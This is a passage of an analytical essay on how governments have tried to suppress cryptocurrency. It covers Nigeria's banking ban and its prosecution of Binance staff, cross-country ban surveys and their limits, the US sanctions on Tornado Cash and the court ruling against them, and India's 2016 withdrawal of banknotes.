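Bola Tinubu became president in May 2023 after promising to make the rules on digital assets friendlier to business, as African Business reported. He suspended Emefiele within two weeks of taking office, and Emefiele's successor lifted the ban.

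The ban also put the central bank in conflict with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises investments and wanted to regulate the firms that the central bank was keeping out of the banks. In September 2020 the commission had announced that it would treat digital assets as securities unless someone proved otherwise. After the central bank's letter, it stopped admitting cryptocurrency firms to its trial programme until they could open bank accounts. It issued licensing rules in May 2022, but a licence was of little use to an exchange that no bank would serve. That November it ruled out including cryptocurrency until the regulators agreed on standards to protect investors, according to PYMNTS's *Central Bank of Nigeria Lifts Ban on Transacting in Crypto*. Meanwhile, a new money-laundering law had made cryptocurrency firms responsible for checking their customers and reporting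 suspicious payments.

Nigeria also faced pressure from abroad. In February 2023 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put Nigeria on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The organization requires its members to license and supervise cryptocurrency firms. Foreign banks are wary of grey-listed countries, and Semafor cites research linking a listing to a fall in capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP. That loss would have been much larger than anything Nigeria stood to gain from keeping exchanges out of its banks.

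Exchanges had lobbied against the ban from the start, and Paxful opened an office in the capital, Abuja, to do so. David Omojomolo, an economist at Capital Economics, told Semafor that the government also seemed to want a share of a profitable business. None of these accounts describes mass protests or an economy that could not cope without cryptocurrency. Dependence seems to have mattered indirectly, by keeping the trade alive until officials decided they would rather be able to observe it.

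The new rules let regulators see more cryptocurrency activity. A bank could open an account for a cryptocurrency firm only if the firm had a licence from the securities regulator. The bank had to set limits on transactions and could not allow cash withdrawals from the account. Banks still could not hold or trade cryptocurrency themselves.

### The case against Binance

The truce lasted about two months. The government had let the naira float in June 2023, and the official price of a dollar rose from 641 naira that month to 1,538 on 1 March 2024, according to Templars' *Navigating the Regulatory Headwinds for Crypto Exchanges in Nigeria* (2024). Traders on Binance's P2P market posted naira prices for USDT, which served as a public exchange rate for the dollar and showed a much weaker naira than the official rate. Officials blamed the exchanges, and the central bank's governor accused them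 of manipulating the market, although the prices could equally have reflected what people were already willing to pay for scarce dollars.

The government reportedly told internet providers to block several exchanges' websites. In February it detained Binance executives who were in Nigeria, and in March it charged one of them, an American compliance officer named Tigran Gambaryan, with money laundering. He and Binance denied the accusations. Nigeria held him until October 2024, when it dropped the charges. By then, Binance had removed the naira from its platform. Although Bitcoin itself has no staff, the government could arrest employees of the company that ran the most convenient place to trade it for naira.

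Investigators also examined 1,146 domestic bank accounts that they suspected were being used to manipulate the currency market through cryptocurrency platforms, and won a court order to freeze 105 accounts. The central bank stopped four financial technology companies from taking new customers for several weeks. Some of these companies warned users that they would close any account used to trade cryptocurrency.

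Researchers disagree about what this achieved. DL News' *Why crypto-loving Nigerians slashed their use of stablecoins by $14bn* cites Chainalysis figures showing that Nigeria's stablecoin volume fell by 38% to $23.6 billion in the year to July 2024, and attributes the fall to the crackdown. The IMF, by contrast, links the action against Binance to temporary spikes in stablecoin flows.

The timing suggests the crackdown cannot explain most of the fall. A 38% drop to $23.6 billion means the previous year's volume was about $38 billion. The crackdown began roughly seven months into the year. At the old pace, people would have traded about $22 billion by then, leaving less than $2 billion for the next five months. Volume must therefore have fallen earlier, unless trading almost stopped after February. That seems unlikely, since DL News itself reports that people moved to Telegram groups. The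 naira's collapse may be a better explanation. Someone who put 100,000 naira a month into stablecoins could buy $156 worth in June 2023 but only $65 worth the following March.

There is also little sign that removing Binance helped the naira. A dollar cost 1,535 naira at the end of 2024, almost exactly what it had cost on 1 March. The naira had stopped falling, but the central bank had also tightened monetary policy, which is at least as likely to be the cause.

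### Licensing in 2025 and 2026

Nigeria kept the licensing system while prosecuting Binance. In August 2024 the securities regulator gave provisional licences to two local exchanges, Busha and Quidax. The Investments and Securities Act 2025 then classified digital assets as securities, which settled much of the old dispute between the regulators. In October 2025 Nigeria left the grey list.

Exchanges that want a bank account must now accept close supervision. Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) describes the rules as they stood in June. Exchanges report their transactions to the tax authority every month and link each one to a customer's tax number. Banks must block withdrawals from the account of any exchange whose licence has expired. Regulators do not tolerate anonymous P2P platforms, although the guide doesn't explain how they would stop two people from trading in a private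 chat. The minimum capital for an exchange has risen fourfold to 2 billion naira (about $1.5 million), and the guide predicts that this will push small firms to merge or close.

In August 2026 the securities regulator proposed more detailed rules. Exchanges would pay a registration fee of 30 million naira and carry fraud insurance worth at least a quarter of their minimum capital (Daily Trust, *Nigeria*, 2026). Their chief executives would also have to be based in Nigeria (Ncube, *Nigeria Would Make Crypto Exchanges Base Their Chief Executive There*, 2026). In 2024 the government could detain Binance's staff only because they had travelled to Nigeria, but under the proposed rule every exchange would always have an executive there whom it could detain.

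Stablecoins are the hardest part to control, because their issuers are abroad and more businesses now use them. The IMF finds that small importers increasingly pay foreign suppliers in stablecoins and some larger firms have begun experimenting with them. A new banking ban would therefore probably disrupt more trade than the first one did. The IMF expects suppression to be "only partly effective" and considers a stable naira the best defence. It thinks the naira's recent stability has already weakened the incentive to switch to stablecoins on a large scale.

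In November 2026 the central bank published its own rules for digital assets that are not securities, including stablecoins (Obiechina, 2026, *CBN Introduces New Regulatory Framework for Non-Security VASPs, others*). To issue a stablecoin tied to a foreign currency, a company needs capital of 15 billion naira, or about $11 million (NigerianEye, 2026, *CBN Tightens Cryptocurrency Regulations, Introduces N15bn Capital Requirement*). That is a small sum for the companies behind USDT and USDC, but they may see no need to apply for a licence, since Nigerians already use their tokens. Businesses already operating in Nigeria have 180 days to apply (Anthony-Uko, 2026, *CBN Gives Crypto Operators 180 Days To Get Licensed*), so the first deadline falls in about May 2027.

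## Cryptocurrency bans in other countries

China, India and Nigeria have large cryptocurrency markets, so their bans attracted most of the attention. Dozens of other governments have restricted cryptocurrency, but a ban that worked in a small country would rarely make the news. The famous cases may therefore make bans look less effective than they usually are.

### How many countries have a ban

The Law Library of Congress (2021) surveyed cryptocurrency laws worldwide in November 2021, separating absolute bans, which make cryptocurrency illegal, from implicit bans, which close exchanges or stop banks from serving people who trade it. According to Business Insider, absolute bans rose only from 8 in 2018 to 9 in 2021, while implicit bans, the kind India and Nigeria imposed, rose from 15 to 42.

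Even the short list of absolute bans is uncertain. News reports on the survey agree on Algeria, Bangladesh, China, Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Qatar and Tunisia, but Business Insider lists Nepal as the ninth country, while *Crypto is fully banned in China and 8 other countries* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) lists Oman.

The newest count comes from the Financial Action Task Force, the body that put Nigeria on its grey list. FATF (2026) asked governments about their approach to cryptocurrency and the firms that deal in it, and compared the answers with earlier years:

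| Survey | Governments answering | Full bans | Partial bans | Share with any ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 147 | 14 | 6 | 14% |
| 2025 | 163 | 17 | 16 | 20% |
| 2026 | 144 | 21 | 12 | 23% |

In 2023, 11% of responding governments had a ban, and FATF describes a steady increase since then. But the share rose between 2025 and 2026 only because fewer governments responded. The number with a ban was 33 in both years. The bans did become stricter on balance, with four more full bans and four fewer partial ones. Partial bans often let people invest in cryptocurrency but not pay with it.

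FATF did not verify the answers it received, and 58 of the 205 countries and territories in its network did not respond. FATF and the Law Library also define a ban differently, so the difference between FATF's 33 bans and the Law Library's 51 doesn't show that bans are disappearing. Bans are clearly still common, especially in the Middle East and North Africa.

### Pakistan, Algeria and Malaysia

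Pakistan is moving from prohibition to licensing. Trading was formally illegal there in 2023, when the country ranked eighth in Chainalysis's index of cryptocurrency use. In July 2025 it passed a Virtual Assets Act, which created a regulator for the industry. According to the OECD's review of Asian markets, *Developments in crypto-asset markets*, Pakistan received cryptocurrency worth 26% of its GDP in the twelve months to June 2025, before the act was passed.

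These inflows are transfers rather than income, but they are far too large to support a claim that Pakistan had eliminated cryptocurrency nationwide. The OECD links them to money sent from abroad and to limited access to formal finance. Telling banks to avoid cryptocurrency has little effect on families that can't easily use a bank.

Pakistan's prohibition may nevertheless have suppressed some trade. Cryptocurrency inflows were almost 50% of GDP in Viet Nam, which is also only now introducing a law to regulate the industry. In Cambodia they were 28%, about the same as in Pakistan. These countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the prohibition reduced trade.

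Algeria, by contrast, tightened its 2018 cryptocurrency ban with a new law in 2025. Any measure of Algerian use before then therefore reflects only the weaker ban, and it is too early to say much about the stricter one.

Malaysia's experience shows the limits of relying on the power grid to stop mining. Miners there steal electricity, and the national power company puts its losses at $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025. The OECD reports almost 14,000 suspected sites across the country. The company suffered these losses even though it had a strong reason to find the mines, unlike some local officials and power producers in China, who gained from protecting them.

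The losses average about $70,000 per site. If every site had run for the whole period, each would have taken roughly $1,000 of electricity a month. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would power four or five modern mining machines, which fit in a spare room. Many sites presumably ran for a shorter time and were larger, but most were probably far smaller than the warehouses that China closed in 2021. A power company can cut off a miner in minutes once it knows the address, so when there are thousands of small sites, most of the effort goes into finding them.

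### Whether governments enforce their bans

A ban may fail because nobody enforces it, rather than because users evade the police. In 2026, 16 of the 21 governments with a full ban told FATF that they had acted against firms operating illegally, up from 9 of 17 the year before. FATF's summary nevertheless says that governments with bans "have not progressed" in taking such action, and the report does not explain the contradiction. Even on the more favourable figures, five of the 21 governments reported no such action.

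FATF also grades countries on how well their laws meet its standards for cryptocurrency. Of the 33 governments with a full or partial ban, 22 have a grade, and 6 of those (27%) are "largely compliant". Among all graded countries, 35% are at least largely compliant. Countries with bans do somewhat worse, but most countries fall short whether or not they have a ban. The grades cover written money-laundering rules, so a country could do badly on them while having very little cryptocurrency trade.

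### Why high use under a ban proves little

In July 2025 the *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, covered 75 countries, of which 10 had general bans and 20 had partial ones. The Council reported that use was still high in countries with bans, "suggesting that bans are generally ineffective". Axios (2024) quoted the same conclusion a year earlier, when the tracker covered 60 countries and also listed 10 general bans.

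The way the Atlantic Council chose countries for its tracker is one reason to doubt this. It took the members of the G20, a group of large economies, and added the countries with the highest use. Suppose ten countries outside the G20 ban cryptocurrency, and five of the bans work so well that use collapses. Those five will no longer be among the countries with the highest use, so the tracker will tend to leave them out and include the five where the bans failed.

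Governments tend to ban cryptocurrency where demand is already high or money is leaving the country. In a 2023 paper for the G20, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, explained why demand is often stronger in poorer countries. Their currencies are less stable, more of their people lack bank accounts, and sending money abroad costs more. They also have more capital controls, which are limits on moving money across the border, and cryptocurrency offers a way around them. A weak currency and strict capital controls also give a government more reason to ban cryptocurrency.

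Reinsberg (2026), in *The Adoption of Money Innovations*, found a similar pattern in data from many countries. Financial instability and poor access to bank finance appeared to drive cryptocurrency use. A simple comparison of countries with and without bans will therefore attribute some effects of a weak currency to the ban.

Suppose that people in a country with 40% inflation would each trade $100 of cryptocurrency per year if it were legal, and people in a country with 2% inflation would each trade $20. The first country bans trading, which reduces it to $50 per person, while the second allows it. Someone who saw only the $50 and the $20 might conclude that bans encourage people to trade, even though the ban cut trade in half.

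The Atlantic Council also reports that cryptocurrency use is only weakly correlated with how restrictive a country's rules are. This correlation doesn't show whether bans reduce use. Bans may have no effect, or they may reduce use while high use also leads countries to impose them, in which case the two effects would partly cancel out.

Low use under a ban doesn't prove that the ban worked, either. A country with a trusted currency or few internet users may have had little demand before the ban. If a ban pushes traders onto VPNs or into private deals, the usual estimates of national use will also be too low.

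Following one country over time avoids some of these problems, especially if it can be compared with similar countries that have no ban. Pakistan may soon allow researchers to study the reverse case, in which a ban ends. If trade rises sharply once licensed exchanges open there, the ban was probably holding it back, though researchers would have to allow for licensed trade being easier to count.

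### What the cross-country studies found

Feinstein and Werbach used an unusually large set of events to find that regulation does not systematically move traders across borders. They gathered 89 regulatory announcements affecting China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These details are from a research review by Dufouleur (2026) in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*, a working paper of the French central bank. For each announcement, Feinstein and Werbach looked for trading volume above or below what they would have expected without the news, and they found no significant effect on local trading.

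Dufouleur writes that they found an effect on worldwide trading, but in The Regulatory Review they report none, at least for Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded cryptocurrencies. They therefore argue that driving business abroad should not be a government's first concern when it considers new rules. But the announcements didn't reduce trading at home either, which is less encouraging for a government that wants to suppress cryptocurrency.

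Other studies of announcements reached different results. Dufouleur describes one by Park and colleagues, who used only 16 events and found that trading volume fell in response. The IMF and FSB paper cites research by Copestake and others that also found a significant drop in volume after governments announced tighter rules. The results probably depend on which events the researchers include, since a new licence form is unlikely to have the same effect as an order to close every exchange. Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, distinguished types of news and found that general bans, or treating tokens as securities, hurt markets most. News of limits on dealings with banks and other regulated firms had a smaller effect.

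China's closure of its exchanges in 2017 is the clearest example of a severe order. In *Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets*, Borri and Shaknov (2020) found an unprecedented drop in trading on the Chinese market, while trading rose in South Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars, and on Chinese peer-to-peer exchanges. Bitcoin's relative price also rose in those markets, which suggests that buyers had moved there.

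The rise in trading on Chinese peer-to-peer exchanges is good evidence of leakage. The rise in trading in foreign currencies is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from won or yen trading data how many of the buyers were Chinese. Trading in Seoul and Tokyo would also have grown anyway, because late 2017 was the height of a worldwide boom.

Two newer studies use prices to test whether a ban cuts a country off from the world market. If traders can move money and bitcoin freely, they will buy where bitcoin is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the prices match. Dufouleur measured the gap this way:

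price gap = |local price in dollars ÷ US price − 1|

Dufouleur recorded when cryptocurrency rules took effect in 28 countries and sorted the rules into seven types. Dufouleur then compared the number of rules in force with the gap between local and US bitcoin prices. If bitcoin costs $50,000 in the United States, a local price equivalent to either $48,000 or $52,000 counts as a 4% gap. The comparison covered 22 currencies from September 2013 and allowed for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same week.

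More regulation generally went with smaller gaps between local prices and the US price. Securities laws and rules for banks and payment firms, for example, narrowed the gap. Partial bans, most of them aimed at banks, widened it. These effects appeared only over the long term, which may be another reason why studies of the days around an announcement often find little effect.

Partial bans were also associated with lower local prices. This is some evidence of suppression, because a ban that mainly kept sellers away would have raised prices. The lower prices also make capital flight a less likely explanation for the wider gaps, since people trying to get money out of a country would bid local prices up. The analysis leaves out the Indian rupee, so it doesn't cover one of the best-known banking bans.

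Seikku and Sifat (2026), in *Bitcoin bans & regulatory segmentation in digitally native asset markets*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They studied bans in 19 countries between 2013 and 2024, using statistical models of how turbulence spreads between markets. If a ban sealed off a country, a crash in New York should no longer affect prices there. In four tests, they found no significant difference in this respect between countries with strict and liberal rules. China and Russia partly separated their markets from the rest of the world, while some smaller markets became more closely tied to it after a ban.

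The two studies are compatible because a local price can stay 4% below the US price all year and still rise and fall with it every day. Dufouleur would then find a gap, while Seikku and Sifat would find a connected market.

Neither study measures how much people trade. If a ban closes a country's exchanges and drives away nine traders in ten, the remaining traders may well take their prices from a foreign website. Local prices would then follow the world price more closely, even though most trading had stopped. This could explain the odd result for smaller markets. Seikku and Sifat's finding is therefore strong evidence that bans don't seal off a national market, but weak evidence that they don't suppress trading.

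### The closest thing to a lasting removal

None of these surveys or studies identifies a country where a ban has eliminated cryptocurrency use. China comes closest to lasting success. Its public exchanges for trading bitcoin against yuan closed in 2017 and have not reopened, but private trading continued.

The part of China's ban aimed at exchanges worked because the state could act against a few companies that needed Chinese banks, without having to find each customer. It has also lasted far longer than the banking bans in India and Nigeria, so the exchanges had little reason to keep their software and staff in China and wait for it to end.

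How much Russia's own restrictions separated its market from the rest of the world is less clear, because Western sanctions have cut many Russian banks off from foreign payments since 2022. That would make it harder for traders to close price gaps with foreign markets even if Russia had no restrictions. Seikku and Sifat found that market size and economic development together accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how effective the rules were.

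### The official case against blanket bans, and the case for them

The IMF and FSB advise against treating a ban as an "easy option". They argue that a blanket ban on everything from trading to mining can be expensive and technically difficult to enforce. It gives people more reason to evade the rules, which may increase money laundering, and it may push activity to other countries. In their view, sound economic policy and a credible central bank are the best protection. Blockworks' *Crypto bans in emerging economies might be unenforceable* reports a similar warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

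The headline of CoinDesk's *Blanket Crypto Bans Won't Work, IMF and FSB Warn in Joint Paper* (2023) goes further than the joint paper's advice. The IMF and FSB accept that a government might impose targeted restrictions, or broad ones for a limited time. A targeted restriction might apply to one product, such as tokens designed to hide who is paying, or to one activity, such as payments in Ukraine or advertising in Singapore, Spain and the United Kingdom. It might also apply to one kind of firm, as in the paper's example of banks in Nigeria. Nigeria withdrew its order to banks three months after the paper came out.

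The IMF and FSB do not estimate how much a ban costs to enforce or how much activity it displaces. Their argument is plausible and consistent with the growth of private trading in China and Nigeria, but it is based more on how cryptocurrency works than on measured results.

Supporters of bans are mostly worried about monetary policy. CoinDesk reports that countries such as India asked international bodies to recommend stronger prohibitions, because widespread cryptocurrency use threatens emerging economies more than rich ones. The IMF and FSB accept much of this premise, and warn that if people can easily move savings into dollar stablecoins, money may leave a country faster in a crisis and the government may struggle to manage the exchange rate. A government can reduce that risk without stopping every trade, if it keeps the amounts small enough that a sudden outflow would not endanger the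 currency.

A ban that some people evade can also protect those who would otherwise have bought cryptocurrency casually. The OECD found that small investors bore a disproportionate share of the losses when prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and that Asia was at the centre of the downturn. A ban most easily deters casual buyers like these, though people who continue to trade lose the protection of regulators and courts.

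Licensing, like a ban, is hard to enforce. It requires officials who can inspect exchanges, understand their accounts and find firms that never applied. The IMF and FSB note that many poorer countries lack such officials, and suggest that temporary restrictions might give them time to build the expertise. In FATF's latest survey, 95 governments required cryptocurrency firms to have a licence or register, but 19 of them had not yet licensed or registered any. Of the 95, 71% had taken enforcement or similar action against a firm, compared with 76% of the governments with full bans.

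Those two percentages suggest that governments with bans are no less active than those with licences. They can't show which approach works better, because a government that acted once counts the same as one that acts every week. A government that bans cryptocurrency gives up the kind of oversight that Nigeria gained from licensing, but a state that cannot supervise exchanges may still be able to tell its banks not to serve them.

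## US sanctions on Tornado Cash, software without an operator

The bans in China, India and Nigeria were mostly orders to banks, exchanges and power companies. In August 2022 the United States instead tried to ban the use of a program, Tornado Cash, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain and hides who paid whom. No company operates its core, and the people who wrote it can no longer change it or turn it off.

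### How the makers gave up control

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It has its own address, can hold cryptocurrency, and runs whenever a user sends it a suitable transaction. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court judgment on the sanctions, distinguishes smart contracts that someone can still change from "immutable" ones, which nobody can alter or remove. A developer can make a smart contract immutable but cannot undo this.

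A group including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash in 2019. It mainly consists of pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency). A user deposits 1 ether and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves to the pool that they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and withdraws 1 ether to a new address. An observer has a one in five chance of guessing who made the withdrawal if five people have money in the pool, and a one in a thousand chance if a thousand people do. Each user's privacy therefore depends on other people using the pool, much as someone who accepts bitcoin depends on others to accept it later.

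In 2020 the developers gave up control of the pools in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty smart contracts immutable. People still ran the parts around the pools. Users could make deposits and withdrawals through a website, and relayers submitted withdrawals for a fee so that the new address didn't need any ether of its own. Holders of the TORN token could vote on optional features, but not on the pools.

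Some users had good reasons to want privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the people who later sued, used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But these users lost privacy rather than a livelihood. The case is therefore a test of whether a state can suppress a program that nobody can turn off, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if an economy relied on one.

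### What the sanctions forbade

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) claims that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion probably includes a lot of lawful money, because the thefts listed add up to only about $560 million, and Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was connected to laundering.

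The order prohibited Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing in Tornado Cash's property or providing it with funds, goods or services. OFAC listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Most foreigners could legally keep using Tornado Cash, so its use would not have fallen to zero even if everyone had obeyed.

OFAC offered licences to Americans who wanted to retrieve money from the pools. It also said people could still work with the open-source code as long as they didn't use it to pool or transfer money. A site that only published the code therefore faced less legal risk than one that let visitors make deposits.

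The sanctions could not stop the program itself, so their effect depended on the people and companies around it. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline and some exchanges began blocking transactions with the listed addresses, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024). The pools still worked, but users had to reach them without those websites. Circle, which issues USDC, could freeze the USDC that some pools held, but ether has no issuer that could do the same.

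### How far use fell, and what recovered

Brownworth and colleagues counted every deposit and withdrawal in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%.

The sanctions were probably the main cause of the decline in Tornado Cash's use, given the timing. The total value of TORN tokens was rising until the day before the announcement and fell by 60% within days, and activity in the pools dropped sharply at the same time. However, the study has no unsanctioned mixer for comparison, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply in 2022, which would have reduced use anyway.

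People withdrew a lot of money at first, but the pools then gradually refilled. The study compares the average amount in each pool before and after the sanctions:

| Pool | Change in number of deposits held | Change in ether held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | +1,538 | +154 |
| 1 ether | +575 | +575 |
| 10 ether | +163 | +1,627 |
| 100 ether | −43 | −4,314 |

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash remained viable as a privacy tool. This seems right for small sums, but the gains in the three smaller pools made up for only about half of the ether lost from the largest. The "before" average also includes 2020, when the pools were new, so the recovery looks stronger than it would if compared with the months just before the sanctions. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three quarters. Since one person can make many deposits, a full pool may conceal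 fewer people than it used to.

In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025. They report that transactions on all three fell by more than 90% within a month and had not recovered by June 2025, and that the Ethereum pools, which had held over 200,000 ether, lost more than two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking.

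The second paper's own totals don't fit this account. Total deposits minus total withdrawals leave about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, roughly a quarter below the earlier level. The 90% fall is also measured from a claimed average of 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions. At that rate the pools would have received over 500,000 deposits by August 2022, but the paper's total up to 2025 is only about 202,000. The 3,800 was probably typical of a few busy weeks, and the New York study's 72% is a better estimate of the lasting fall. The second paper's most useful finding is that use fell on all three blockchains in the same week, which suggests that people were reacting to the law and not to a problem with Ethereum.

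Thieves had little reason to obey the order because they were already breaking the law. Willett notes that North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. But someone laundering thousands of ether needs other large deposits to hide among, and the largest pool recovered least. The sanctions may therefore have hindered launderers by scaring away other users.

### Why the transactions still went through

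Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022. Each validator locks up 32 ether as a deposit, and the network picks a validator at random to add each new block. Most validators leave the choice of transactions to specialist firms called builders. Builders assemble blocks and offer them through intermediaries called relays. The validator usually takes the offer that pays most, without seeing what is in the block. Builders can leave out Tornado Cash transactions, relays can reject blocks that contain them, and validators can choose to use only relays that reject such blocks.

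Some relays promised to follow the sanctions. Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* that all of them still let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than other relays did. Many of the lapses came just after OFAC updated its list. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on how blocks are built, found that sanctioned transactions waited a median of about 15 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for others, a difference users would hardly have noticed.

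Builders were slow to cooperate too. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose between September 2022 and August 2023. On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including these transactions. Titan Builder, a firm that made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that major builders still processed.

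Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the ruling, which made it clearer that the sanctions were legal. But on 23 August, six days after the ruling, US prosecutors announced criminal charges against Storm and Semenov. Builders may have been reacting to the charges as much as to the ruling, and the study can't separate their effects.

Ethereum's resistance to censorship was less fragile than the study claims. The study calls it fragile because it relied so heavily on Titan, but if Titan had given in, a smaller builder or a validator who builds their own blocks could have taken its place. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a transaction that only a tenth of blocks would include waits about two minutes on average. If 99% of blocks excluded it, the average wait would be 20 minutes. To stop the transactions entirely, validators would have had to reject any block that contained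 one, which could have split the ledger into two competing versions. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to reject such blocks.

It is less clear why some firms kept processing the transactions. Validators earned 15 to 23% less in fees from blocks that contained them, and some validators avoided such blocks. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) concludes that the large validators that accepted these blocks did so because they value resistance to censorship. That may be true of some, but the fee comparison doesn't rule out money as a motive. A block's fees depend mostly on its other transactions, and a builder with spare room in a block earns a little more by adding another transaction that pays a fee. Some validators may also have left their software settings unchanged.

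Few of the builders and validators had received a direct order, and many may have been outside the United States, so the study measures cooperation rather than legal compliance. Users cooperated most, builders less, and validators least. The suppression came largely from people who decided that using or serving Tornado Cash was not worth the legal risk. A state can get a lot of suppression this way with little effort, but it can't rely on the same response when a system is worth more to its users.

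### The ruling that nobody owned the code

Six users, including Almeida, had sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions began. The Texas court ruled against them in 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

The case depended on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it, such as the power to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the immutable pools, so he concluded that they are not property and the law does not cover them.

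The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts, and the Texas court had agreed, comparing them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to the public. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it. He added that a contract needs at least two parties, and nobody was on the other side of the pools. In his view, the pools were not a service either, because a service involves human effort and they were only a tool.

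The narrow ruling did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could sanction, and it did not rule out action against smart contracts that someone still controls, such as the one that kept the list of relayers. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the law, but said that only Congress could fix them.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and notified the Texas court (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). It explained that the case raised "novel legal and policy issues" (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025). It then told the court there was nothing left to decide, DL News reported, but the users objected. On 28 April the judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing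 them (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025).

By then the sanctions had been in force for more than two and a half years, longer than India's unlawful banking ban. Cristodaro and colleagues found no visible rise in transactions or new users after the delisting, though their data cover only the first three months. People who had stopped using Tornado Cash may have found other ways to keep their payments private, or may still have feared prosecution.

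### Holding people responsible for code they cannot control

The Fifth Circuit's ruling was about sanctions on code and did not protect the people who wrote it. Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev on money-laundering charges within days of the sanctions, and the American charges against Storm and Semenov covered money laundering and sanctions violations. Such cases can discourage other developers and remove the people who maintain the website, but they cannot stop the pools. Similarly, prosecuting the maker of an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, would not delete existing copies.

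Prosecution works better against a mixer that someone runs, because the state can arrest the person who keeps it going. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that another US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling gives developers an incentive to give up control of their code early, since code that someone can change may count as property. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out a conflict with legislation requiring that smart contracts used by decentralized autonomous organizations be open to amendment. Developers who follow that rule may expose their projects to sanctions. The same incentive works against a proposal by Marino and Juels to put kill switches in smart contracts that AI agents create.

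Congress could close part of this gap by letting OFAC list code that nobody owns. That would make it illegal for Americans to use the code, but the code would still run. In March 2026 the Treasury instead made two requests of Congress, both concerning people and firms that can obey an order. According to Stocktwits' *US Treasury Softens Stance On Crypto Mixers, Citing Legitimate Privacy Needs*, it accepted that mixers have lawful uses and asked for a law that would let financial institutions temporarily freeze suspicious assets during an investigation. It also asked for clearer rules on which participants in decentralized finance must guard against money laundering.

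## Switching off cash and internet access

No state that banned cryptocurrency had an economy that ran on it, so we can learn little from the bans about the consequences of stopping something nearly everyone needs. Cash and internet access are much closer to that case. Neither is decentralized, since a central bank issues the notes and a few licensed companies carry the traffic. A government can therefore stop both, but it is harder to say how long it can bear the consequences.

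### India's withdrawal of banknotes in 2016

At 8:15 pm on 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that India's 500- and 1,000-rupee notes (about $7.50 and $15) would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86% of the currency by value. People could deposit them in a bank until the end of the year but could no longer spend them. Modi said he was targeting untaxed money, corruption and counterfeit notes. The government had printed few replacements to keep the plan secret, and usable cash fell by about 75% overnight.

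The government did not have to collect the old notes by force, because shopkeepers had little reason to accept money that the next person would refuse. Hendrickson and Luther's model of a bitcoin ban uses the same reasoning.

The best estimate of the damage comes from Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Cash and the Economy*. National figures could not isolate the effect, because oil prices and the monsoon were also changing that autumn. The study instead compared more than 500 districts that received new notes at different speeds. India's central bank distributes notes through about 4,000 warehouses called currency chests, and their daily records show how much cash reached each district:

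cash remaining = usable cash in the district ÷ all cash there before the announcement

In December 2016 the median district had 42% of its earlier cash. The worst-supplied tenth of districts had 33% or less, and the best-supplied tenth had 70% or more. Comparing districts is fair only if the central bank did not favour those already doing well, and it probably didn't, because few officials knew of the plan in advance and the bank began adjusting deliveries to local needs only in early 2017. The districts that later ran short had also followed the same trends as the others before November.

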